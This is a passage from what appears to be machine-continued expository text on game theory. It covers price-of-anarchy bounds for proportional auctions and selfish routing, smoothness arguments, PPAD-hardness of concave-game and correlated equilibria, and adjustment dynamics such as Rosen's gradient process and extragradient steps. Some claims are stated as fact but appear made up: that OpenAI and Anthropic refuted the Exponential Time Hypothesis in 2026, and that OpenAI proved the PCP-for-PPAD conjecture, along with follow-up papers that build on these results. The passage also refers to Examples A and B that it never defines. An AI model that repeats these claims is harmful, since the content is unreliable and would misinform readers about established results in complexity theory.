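The bound is nearly exact when one bidder values the whole good at 1 and a great many others value it at slightly more than $\tfrac12$. The high-value bidder gets half the good and the others split the rest, for a total value of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14$. The optimum gives everything to the high-value bidder. That bidder does not bid more because a higher bid would also raise the price of the half it already gets, while a small bidder barely affects the price. With two equal low-value bidders instead of many, the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal value is about 0.798, and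 with ten it is about 0.762.

The loss occurs only because bidders anticipate their effect on the price. Kelly showed in 1997 that bidders who take the price as given reach the optimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis also proved that the 25% bound holds in a network where users bid separately for each link.

One proposal for closing the gap is to charge bidders different prices. In the version that Altman and colleagues study, bidder $i$ pays $b_i/r_i$ for a bid of $b_i$, and the first-order condition becomes $r_i(1-\beta_i)U_i'(\beta_i) = T$. At an optimum where everyone has a positive share, the slopes $U_i'$ are equal, so $r_i$ must be proportional to $1/(1-\beta_i)$. The optimal shares in the division game are 0.8 and 0.2, so player 1 must pay a quarter as much per unit of bid as player 2. A planner must know the optimal shares to calculate this discount, and would then have little need for an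 auction.

Caragiannis and colleagues changed the allocation rule instead. In their mechanism, shares are proportional to $b_i^{1/\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and everyone pays the same price per unit. The equilibrium achieves at least a fraction

$$\frac{1 + 2\sqrt\alpha}{(1 + \sqrt\alpha)^2}$$

of the optimum, and this bound is exact. It is $\tfrac34$ at $\alpha = 1$, which is the Kelly mechanism, $\tfrac89$ at $\alpha = \tfrac14$, and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ falls to zero.

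They also argue that the guarantee fails at the limit itself, where the highest bidders share the good equally. In their example, each of $n$ bidders gets a value of 1 from a share of $1/n$ and no further value from a larger share. Two of them bid 1 and split the good for a total value of 2, although a total of $n$ is possible. But this is an equilibrium only if each winner pays the full bid regardless of the share received. If winners instead paid a common price of 1 per unit, a third bidder could also bid 1, pay $\tfrac13$ for a third of the good, and gain $\tfrac23$.

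### Selfish routing

A similar bound holds for road traffic, in a model with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on delays. Pigou's example has two roads between the same places. One always takes an hour, and the other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, because it is never slower, and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average time would be $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ of an hour, which is the minimum. The average time in equilibrium is therefore $\tfrac43$ of the minimum.

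Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network does worse if every road $e$ has a linear delay $a_ef_e + b_e$, where $f_e$ is its traffic and $a_e$ and $b_e$ are not negative. Their proof sends the traffic through the network in two halves and bounds the cost of each. The variational inequality gives a shorter one. Let $f$ be the equilibrium traffic, $f^*$ the optimal traffic and $C$ the total travel time. Every driver in equilibrium takes a fastest route, so if the delays stayed fixed at their equilibrium levels, rerouting could not lower the total:

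$$C(f) \le \sum_e (a_ef_e + b_e)f_e^* = C(f^*) + \sum_e a_e(f_e - f_e^*)f_e^*.$$

The product $(f_e - f_e^*)f_e^*$ is at most $f_e^2/4$, and $\sum_e a_ef_e^2$ is at most $C(f)$. So $C(f) \le C(f^*) + \tfrac14C(f)$, which rearranges to $C(f) \le \tfrac43C(f^*)$.

How much worse the equilibrium can be than the optimum depends on the shape of the delays, not on the size of the network. If the delay on Pigou's second road is $x^p$, everyone still uses that road at equilibrium, while the optimal average time falls towards zero as $p$ grows. The ratio of equilibrium time to optimal time is about 3.5 at $p = 10$ and has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any continuous delays that never fall with traffic, the equilibrium still takes no more total time than the optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

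The last step of the short proof requires $b_e \ge 0$. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that the ratio is unbounded with negative intercepts in the related model with finitely many travellers, who must each take a single route. This holds even for two travellers and delays that are positive at every traffic level that can occur. A modeller who fits straight lines to measured delays may well get a negative intercept.

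The loss again comes from an externality. An extra driver on a road with delay $\ell(x)$ adds $\ell(x)$ to the total delay through their own trip and $x\,\ell'(x)$ by slowing everyone else on the road. A toll equal to $x\,\ell'(x)$ makes the optimal traffic an equilibrium if all drivers trade off time and money in the same way. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) discusses this marginal-cost pricing. When the delay on every road is proportional to its traffic, an extra driver adds twice the road's delay to the total, so drivers rank the routes correctly without a toll and the equilibrium is optimal.

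### Smoothness

Many proofs of such bounds share one pattern, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, named a smoothness argument. Let $x^*$ be a social optimum. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu > -1$, if

$$\sum_i u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(x^*) - \mu W(x) \quad \text{for every profile } x.$$

At an equilibrium $x$, no player gains by switching to $x_i^*$, so $W(x)$ is at least the left-hand side. Hence $W(x) \ge \lambda W(x^*) - \mu W(x)$, which gives

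$$W(x) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(x^*).$$

In Example A with two players and $x^* = (3,3)$, the left-hand side is $54 - 3X$, which equals $\tfrac38 \cdot 36 + \tfrac12W(x) + \tfrac12(X-9)^2$. The last term is never negative, so the game is smooth with $\lambda = \tfrac38$ and $\mu = -\tfrac12$. This guarantees that the equilibrium achieves at least $\tfrac34$ of $W(x^*)$, and no other $\lambda$ and $\mu$ give a better bound for this $x^*$. The equilibrium actually achieves $\tfrac89$ of $W(x^*)$.

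In return, the method gives a bound that also holds away from equilibrium. The inequality holds for every strategy profile, so we can average it over any lottery or any sequence of play. Roughgarden proved that the same bound applies to mixed and correlated equilibria. It also applies to the average payoff of players who learn without regret, meaning that each earns on average almost as much as any fixed strategy would have earned against the others' actual choices.

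Bounds that hold only in equilibrium provide no such guarantee. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated ten bidders in the Kelly mechanism who adjusted their bids using a standard learning rule. One bidder valued the good at between 0.9 and 1, and the rest valued it at 0.1 or less. The average total value was 0.504, well below three quarters of the optimum. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos proved that no-regret play in this mechanism achieves at least 26.8% of the optimum, and Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014) later improved this bound in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*.

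With continuous strategies, small deviations can give sharper bounds. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, studied players who can split their traffic among several routes. The local version of the condition replaces each player's payoff after the full switch to $x_i^*$ with its tangent estimate:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[u_i(x) + \langle \nabla_i u_i(x),\, x_i^* - x_i\rangle\Bigr] \ge \lambda W(x^*) - \mu W(x).$$

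The first-order conditions make the inner products at most zero in equilibrium, so the same bound follows. If payoffs are concave, the tangent estimate is at least the true payoff, which makes this condition easier to satisfy. In Example A it holds with $\lambda = \tfrac23$ and $\mu = -\tfrac14$, because the left side exceeds the right by $\tfrac34(X-8)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The bound is $\tfrac23 \div \tfrac34 = \tfrac89$, which is exactly the fraction of the optimal total payoff that the players get in equilibrium.

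The local argument extends to correlated equilibria, because a player can move a small fraction of the way from the recommended strategy towards $x_i^*$. It does not apply to all no-regret learners, who are only guaranteed to do as well as the best fixed strategy.

For costs, the inequalities reverse and the bound becomes $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. Suppose a few firms divide their traffic among roads with linear delays. On a road with delay $aX + b$, a firm with traffic $x_i$ has a marginal cost of $aX + b + ax_i$, the quantity from which *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank--Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) builds the game's variational inequality. The left-hand side of the local condition for this road is

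$$(aX + b)X^* + a\sum_i x_i(x_i^* - x_i).$$

Each $x_i(x_i^* - x_i)$ is at most $(x_i^*)^2/4$, so their sum is at most $(X^*)^2/4$. Also, $XX^* \le \tfrac13X^2 + \tfrac34(X^*)^2$. The expression is therefore at most the road's optimal cost plus a third of its actual cost. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = \tfrac13$, total cost in equilibrium is at most $\tfrac32$ times the minimum. Roughgarden and Schoppmann characterised the worst case for general delays and found that it gets worse as the delays become less linear. If each traveller must choose a single route, the bound for linear delays is $\tfrac52$.

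Smoothness is also connected to Minty solutions, the profiles that the pseudogradient never points away from. If the local condition holds with $\mu = \lambda - 1$, every equilibrium is optimal. The inner products at any profile $x$ then sum to at least $\lambda(W(x^*) - W(x)) \ge 0$, so the optimum is a Minty solution. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) proves a general version of this connection.

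### Objections to worst-case ratios

The worst equilibrium may be unlikely to occur. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) concludes that equilibria that reach the worst-case bounds are probably rare, and that players may avoid them by randomising among their best responses. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) acknowledges a similar criticism of one of its own examples, in which gradient steps from a random starting point almost surely lead to the best equilibrium. The criticism also applies to Example B, where the price of anarchy of $\tfrac14$ comes from an equilibrium that is a saddle point of the potential, but not to Example A, where the bad outcome is the only equilibrium.

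The ratio also depends on the baseline from which we measure payoffs. Suppose $n$ firms each control an equal part of the traffic in Pigou's example, and firm $i$ sends $x_i$ along the second road. The firm saves $x_i(1 - X)$ hours compared with using only the first road, so the game is Example A with 1 in place of 12. As $n$ grows, the firms' equilibrium savings fall to zero as a fraction of the optimal savings, but their total travel time in the same equilibrium never exceeds $\tfrac43$ of the minimum.

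The comparison between the equilibrium and the optimum also depends on whose payoffs we include. If Example A describes firms that sell $X$ units at a price of $12 - X$, their customers gain $X^2/2$ from paying less than the goods are worth to them. The total payoff to firms and customers is then $12X - X^2/2$, and the equilibrium achieves a fraction $n(n+2)/(n+1)^2$ of the optimum. This fraction rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows, whereas the firms' total payoff falls towards zero.

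Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, found the same formula for $n$ identical batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. They measured the reduction in the total cost of generating electricity. If the price is linear in demand, a single profit-maximising battery achieves at least three quarters of the possible reduction, for any pattern of demand and any convex limits on how the battery operates. For some convex price functions there is no such guarantee.

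Finally, in a plain sum, one player's gain offsets an equal loss to another. In Example B, the silent transmitter earns 0 at the optimum $(1,0)$ and would prefer the symmetric equilibrium, where it earns $\tfrac14$. The sum is easier to defend if payoffs are in money and the players can compensate each other. If the active transmitter pays the silent one 1 out of its payoff of 2, each ends up with 1. Without payments, the most each can earn when both use equal power is 0.45.

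## Computing an equilibrium and reaching it by adjustment

Every concave game has an equilibrium, but the existence proofs don't bound the time needed to find one. A computer can search for an equilibrium, or the players can start anywhere and keep adjusting their strategies. Both approaches work well for some classes of games, but there is strong evidence that neither is fast for all concave games.

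### Following a line to its end

The problem starts with a huge number of points, some of them joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. We know one point where a line starts. That line must stop somewhere, and the task is to find where it stops or to find either end of any other line.

In the computational version, called End-of-a-Line, the points are the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. One short program computes the next point on a line and another computes the previous one. With $n = 100$ there are more than $10^{30}$ points, so walking along the line can take longer than any computer could run. A search problem belongs to the class PPAD if its solutions are easy to check and a program can translate it into End-of-a-Line in time at most polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in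 PPAD can be translated into it in the same way, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

The proof of Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma contains such a line. In the labelled triangle, a door is an edge between a corner labelled 1 and a corner labelled 2. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, and every other small triangle has two or none. A walk that enters from outside and keeps going through the next door must either end in a fully labelled triangle or leave through another outside door. The number of outside doors is odd, so at least one of these walks ends inside, next to an approximate fixed point. But in $d$ dimensions, with $k$ divisions in each direction, there are about $k^d$ cells that a walk might pass through.

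NP-completeness, the usual sign of a hard problem, does not suit these searches because it applies to questions that can have the answer "no". These searches always have a solution, since a line that starts must end. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, and they would all be easy if P equalled NP. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that certain cryptographic assumptions imply that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

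### Concave games are PPAD-complete

*The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) proves that computing an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than some small $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Computing an exact equilibrium appears to be even harder.

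The proof that the problem is in PPAD requires a computational version of Kakutani's theorem. A program can't list all of a player's best responses, so each set of best responses is described by a program that tests whether a point is nearly in the set and, if not, finds a plane separating the point from the set. The proof also subtracts a small strongly convex term from each payoff so that the near-best responses don't jump when the other players' strategies change slightly. The payoffs need not be smooth.

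For the other direction, they showed that finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard even for maps given by polynomials of bounded degree, and then built games from these maps. A standard way to do this is the imitation game, which Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, also use. For a map $f$ from a box to itself, let one player choose $x$, let the other choose $y$, and let the payoffs be

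$$u_1 = -\|x - y\|^2, \qquad u_2 = -\|y - f(x)\|^2.$$

The first player chooses $x$ to match the second player's choice $y$, and the second chooses $y$ to match $f(x)$, so in equilibrium $x = y = f(x)$. An algorithm that finds equilibria of such games would therefore find fixed points of $f$.

Each payoff in the imitation game is strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so every best response is unique and easy to compute. But Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that finding strategies that are all best responses to one another remains PPAD-hard under this condition, with polynomial payoffs and box-shaped strategy sets.

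This is why existence does not make equilibria easy to find. A fast algorithm for finding the equilibrium that Debreu's or Rosen's theorem guarantees could also find the end of any line. But this is a worst-case result. We solved Examples A and B by hand, and finding an equilibrium of a game with a concave potential only requires maximising one concave function. Monotone games are also easier because their equilibria are Minty solutions, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* covers every game with a Minty solution.

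### Correlated equilibria

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by using a rule to replace the mediator's recommendations with other strategies. For a finite game with a payoff table, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium quickly. Textbooks therefore treat correlated equilibria as easier to compute than Nash equilibria. With continuous strategies, or with too many pure strategies to list, the linear program becomes too large to write down.

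In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where linear inequalities define the strategy sets. They proved a similar hardness result for two-player concave games in which each player chooses $d$ numbers from $[0,1]$ and each player's payoff is quadratic in their own strategy.

The proof for concave games uses the imitation game. When the mediator recommends $x$ to the first player, that player does best by choosing the average of the $y$'s that might have been recommended to the second. When the mediator recommends $y$ to the second player, that player does best by choosing the average of the possible values of $f(x)$. In equilibrium, every recommended $x$ is therefore an average of values of $f$ at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set.

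A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If $f$ rotates a disc by a third of a turn, for example, three points on the edge form a fixed set although only the centre stays put. To get around this, they slow the map down, replacing $f$ with

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha f(x).$$

If $k$ points form a cycle of $f_\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is small, each step is short, so the points are close together and their displacements $f(x) - x$ are nearly equal. The displacements add up to zero around the cycle, so each is nearly zero and every point is an approximate fixed point. General fixed sets require copies of the map at several speeds at once.

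The argument needs a limit on the number of profiles in the lottery. For every polynomial limit, there is an accuracy of the form $d^{-c}$ at which the problem is PPAD-hard. If the lottery may contain about $1/\varepsilon$ profiles, an approximate fixed set is easy to find by applying $f$ repeatedly and recording the profiles visited. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, the result therefore rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $d$ and the number of digits of accuracy, but not one whose running time is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

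For polytope games whose payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, the unconditional result requires exponentially small error. To extend it to errors that shrink only polynomially, Anagnostides and colleagues assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says, roughly, that even approximately satisfying most of the conditions in a certain kind of circuit is PPAD-hard. OpenAI has published a proof of the conjecture, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD.

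Correlated equilibrium becomes easier to compute if players may use only some rules for deviating. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, compare several such relaxations:

- If players may use only linear rules, a polynomial-time algorithm exists even for general concave games.
- If rules come from a larger but still limited family, such as polynomials of fixed degree, and the number of players is constant, an algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For quadratic payoffs, the time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy.
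- With the same limited family but general concave payoffs, very high accuracy is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction. This is true even if each player has only one rule available.

### Finding an equilibrium of positive index

In Example B, the corner equilibria have index $+1$ and the symmetric one has index $-1$. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an equilibrium of positive index in finite two-player games is complete for the class PPADS. This class is like PPAD, except that the answer must be a point where a line stops, while in PPAD the start of another line also counts.

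An older algorithm by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson connects the two ideas. In a nondegenerate game, whose equilibria are isolated and regular, it follows lines between equilibria. One line starts at an artificial point. Every other endpoint is an equilibrium, with index $-1$ if a line starts there and $+1$ if a line stops there. Any algorithm that finds a point where a line stops also solves PPAD problems, so PPADS is at least as hard as PPAD, and nobody knows whether it is harder.

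The theorem concerns exact equilibria, because an approximate equilibrium may not be enough to determine the index. The theorem matters for adjustment because, under many adjustment processes, isolated stable equilibria have index $+1$. However, Kontogiannis and colleagues point out that an equilibrium of index $+1$ need not attract players who follow a particular rule.

### Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

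PPAD-completeness is a statement about translations between problems, so it does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although some more precise lower bounds did. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each.

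In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time as a polynomial in the size of the formula times

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

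Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that, for a fixed error $\varepsilon$, every finite two-player game with $N$ moves per player has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes over only about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ moves. A computer can try all such mixtures in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

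Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein asked in 2015 whether a faster algorithm could find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They translated a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a game with about $2^{\sqrt n}$ moves per player, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$, then $N^{\log_2 N} = 2^n$, so an algorithm much faster than $N^{\log N}$ would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016), Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani used the same hypothesis to extend such bounds to every error below $\tfrac18$ and to related tasks, such as maximising one player's payoff.

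These proofs no longer establish their bounds, because 3-SAT has an algorithm faster than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. The bounds may still be true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to a hypothesis from 1990, which they prove is equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm with running time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict this, since their exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor less than any fixed power of $n$. Repeating the calculation under the 1990 hypothesis rules out time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ for every $\delta > 0$, which is only slightly weaker than the original bound.

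Separate evidence also suggests that near-optimal equilibria are hard to find. According to *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011), Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer showed that finding one is as hard as finding a small group of mutually linked points hidden in a random network.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed error, finding any approximate equilibrium, with no condition on total payoff, takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, assuming a separate Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under that hypothesis, End-of-a-Line takes time $2^{n}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where $n$ is the combined length of the two programs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, note that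 the new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict it, because their savings are within those logarithmic factors.

Without the allowance for logarithmic factors, the hypothesis would require time $2^{cn}$ and would be false. A 3-SAT formula with $O(n)$ variables can express the condition that a point is the end of a line, so the new 3-SAT algorithms solve End-of-a-Line in time $2^{o(n)}$. Rubinstein's bound relies only on the weaker hypothesis. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states the result, a much faster algorithm for approximate equilibria would solve End-of-a-Line in time $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ for some $\delta > 0$, and the 3-SAT algorithms are not nearly that fast.

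Deng and colleagues extended the bound to large errors. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is an approximate equilibrium with error 1, and polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of about 0.31 for two players and $\tfrac12$ for three. Under the hypothesis for PPAD, for every fixed error below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves that error.

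Other lower bounds hold without any hypothesis because they count the payoffs an algorithm must look up. In the quadratic concave games of Anagnostides and colleagues, any algorithm that usually finds a sufficiently accurate correlated equilibrium within the limit on profiles must look up $2^{\Omega(d/\log d)}$ payoff values in the worst case.

### Rosen's gradient process

Suppose now that the players adjust their own strategies. In 1965, Rosen studied a process in which each player moves in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, at a speed proportional to the slope:

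$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = r_i\,\nabla_i u_i(x).$$

If the arrow points out of the strategy set, the player follows only the part that stays inside. Here the weights $r_i$ from diagonal strict concavity determine how quickly each player reacts.

**Theorem (Rosen).** If a concave game with continuous payoff gradients is diagonally strictly concave with weights $r$, this process converges to the unique equilibrium $x^*$ from every starting profile.

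A short proof follows the squared distance to equilibrium, $D = \sum_i \|x_i - x_i^*\|^2$. Cutting off the part of an arrow that leaves a convex set cannot increase the distance to a point in the set, so

$$\tfrac12\frac{dD}{dt} \le \sum_i r_i\,\langle \nabla_i u_i(x),\ x_i - x_i^*\rangle \le \sum_i r_i\,\langle \nabla_i u_i(x) - \nabla_i u_i(x^*),\ x_i - x_i^*\rangle.$$

The second inequality holds because the first-order conditions at $x^*$ make each $\langle \nabla_i u_i(x^*), x_i - x_i^*\rangle$ zero or negative. Diagonal strict concavity makes the last sum negative unless $x = x^*$, so the distance falls whenever $x \neq x^*$. The distance cannot level off at a positive value, because on the compact set of profiles at least that far from $x^*$, the middle sum is continuous and negative, so it stays below some negative number.

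### Best responses and gradient steps in Example A

The fishing game is diagonally strictly concave for any number of players $n$, so the gradient process converges. Away from the boundary of the strategy set, the difference between any two players' efforts shrinks like $e^{-t}$, and the gap between total effort and its equilibrium value shrinks like $e^{-(n+1)t}$.

Suppose instead that players choose their best responses simultaneously. If all of them are $e$ hours above the equilibrium effort, each one's best response is $(n-1)e/2$ hours below it. The error halves each round for two players, stays the same size for three and grows for four or more. Reghinos Theocharis found this pattern for Cournot competition in 1960. The table shows each player's effort when everyone starts at 2 hours, first with full best responses and then with moves only halfway to the best response.

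| Players | Equilibrium | Full best responses | Halfway moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.88, … | 2, 3.5, 3.88, 3.97, … |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, … | 2, 3, 3, 3, … |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.38, 5.44, 0, 6, 0, … | 2, 2.5, 2.38, 2.41, … |

With four players, everyone ends up alternating between staying ashore and fishing for 6 hours. They overshoot because each reacts as if the others won't change their hours.

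The slope of player $i$'s payoff is $12 - S - 2x_i$, where $S$ is the others' total effort, so moving by half the slope leads exactly to the best response, $(12-S)/2$. If all players move at the same time by $\eta$ times their slopes in each round, they converge when $\eta < 2/(n+1)$. Best responses have $\eta = \tfrac12$, so they converge only for $n = 2$. Moving halfway to the best response has $\eta = \tfrac14$ and converges for up to six players. Players can also converge for any $n$ by taking turns, because each best response then raises the concave potential.

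### Leaving the symmetric equilibrium in Example B

The transmitter game has three equilibria, so Rosen's theorem does not apply. With equal weights, and away from the edges of the square, the gradient process gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = -6\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x_1 - x_2) = 2\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

Total power quickly approaches 1, while any difference between the transmitters grows. From $(0.51, 0.49)$, the process moves away from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in a straight line and reaches the corner $(1,0)$ at about $t = 1.96$. Whichever transmitter starts with more power ends at full power, and the other ends at zero. The process converges to the symmetric equilibrium only if the two start with exactly equal power.

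Here, adjustment selects the equilibria with the highest total payoff. Simultaneous best responses need not converge. From $(0,0)$, both transmitters switch to full power, then both switch off, and this cycle repeats forever.

### Cycling and extragradient steps

A game can be monotone and still defeat the gradient process. Suppose two players choose $x$ and $y$ from $[-1,1]$, the first earns $xy$ and the second earns $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. The first player moves at speed $y$ and the second at speed $-x$, so

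$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2xy - 2yx = 0.$$

If the players start within distance 1 of the equilibrium, they circle it forever without getting closer. Rosen's sum is zero for every pair of profiles, which is enough for monotonicity but not for his convergence proof.

With discrete steps of size $\eta$, the players spiral away from the equilibrium, because each step multiplies their squared distance from it by $1 + \eta^2$. For $\eta = \tfrac12$ and a starting distance of 0.1, the distance exceeds 0.9 after 20 steps.

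Galina Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 cures this by looking one step ahead. The players first take a trial step and observe the slopes there. They then return to where they were and take the real step using those slopes:

$$x' = x + \eta\,(y - \eta x), \qquad y' = y - \eta\,(x + \eta y).$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, which is less than 1 for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, the distance falls from 0.1 to about 0.0125 in 20 steps. The trial step works because it lets each player anticipate the other's next move.

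The extragradient method converges in every monotone game whose pseudogradient changes at a bounded rate, if the steps are small enough. Older results on its speed concerned the average of all the profiles played, which can be close to equilibrium even when the current profile is not. But in 2022, Yang Cai, Argyris Oikonomou and Weiqiang Zheng proved that after $T$ steps the gap function at the last profile is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. Noah Golowich and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the method cannot guarantee a faster rate. In 2023, Cai and Zheng reached $1/T$ with a related method that adds a gradually weakening pull towards the starting profile, so that making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

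### What no adjustment process can do

If some other process reached an approximate equilibrium of every concave game in polynomially many steps, each easy to compute, a computer could run it to solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. Two theorems about finite games with mixed strategies show that certain kinds of processes can fail to converge to an equilibrium in some games, however much time the players have.

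Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published the first in 2003. They studied uncoupled processes, in which a player's movement depends on the current profile and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They assumed that the process is smooth and deterministic, runs in continuous time and has no memory beyond the current profile. They also assumed that the linear approximation near an equilibrium determines whether nearby profiles approach it. They proved that no such process converges to equilibrium in every finite game with a single equilibrium.

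The game with payoff $xy$, a rescaled version of matching pennies, shows why. If the first player's payoff remains $xy$ but the second's becomes $-(x-a)y$, the only equilibrium is $(a,0)$, so a process that always converges to equilibrium must be stationary there. The first player's movement cannot depend on $a$, which appears only in the second player's payoff. The first player must therefore be stationary at every $x$ when $y = 0$. By the same reasoning, the second player must be stationary at every $y$ when $x = 0$. So at $(0,0)$ neither player's speed changes with that player's own strategy, and both diagonal entries of the process's Jacobian are zero. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, so under the linear approximation not every nearby profile converges to the equilibrium.

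Rosen's process with equal weights is uncoupled, but it does not contradict the theorem, because Rosen's condition always fails in a finite game, where payoffs are linear in a player's own mixed strategy. The argument does not apply to the extragradient method in the game with payoff $xy$, because the trial step gives a player some information about the other player's payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium in any finite game that has one, without knowing one another's payoffs.

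Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved the second theorem in 2023. They showed that for some games, no process makes every equilibrium a rest point while avoiding all other recurrent behaviour, such as cycles. A process here is any continuous, deterministic rule, in discrete or continuous time, that maps the current mixed profile to the next. It need not be uncoupled, so every player may know all the payoffs.

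The obstacle is the shape of the set of equilibria, which in one game is a closed loop. A process that met the requirements would have to move the whole set of profiles continuously towards that loop while keeping every point on the loop fixed. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the set of profiles does not.

Games with such a loop are rare, and a small change in the payoffs can remove it. However, Milionis and colleagues proved a similar result for approximate equilibria with a small enough error, and it holds for a set of games with positive volume. The theorem does not rule out a process that reaches some equilibrium from every starting point. For example, a rule can send every profile straight to one chosen equilibrium, but it then moves players away from all the other equilibria.

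Correlated equilibrium is a less demanding target, and players can approach it without coordinating if each has low swap regret, meaning that no fixed rule for replacing their past strategies would have raised their average payoff by much. In finite games with few moves, simple learning rules achieve this quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in games with sequences of moves, where a strategy is a plan with $d$ numbers, some sequences of payoffs force any learner, even one with unlimited computing power, to play for a number of rounds exponential in a power of $d$ before swap regret falls to $1/\text{poly}(d)$. But an adversary chooses the payoffs in the proof, so players who face one another, or a computer that uses some other method, might still find a correlated equilibrium faster.

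## Laboratory experiments and field measurements

In Example A, four players never settle if they always switch fully to their best responses, but they reach the equilibrium if they move only part of the way toward them. Experiments can show whether people adjust fully or partially.

In a laboratory game, the experimenter chooses the payoffs. Participants enter numbers on a computer, and a formula turns these into points that the experimenter exchanges for cash. We can then calculate the equilibrium exactly, as long as the participants care only about their own cash. If some of them also enjoy beating the others, their payoffs are different, and the equilibrium may be too.

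### Four firms and one equilibrium

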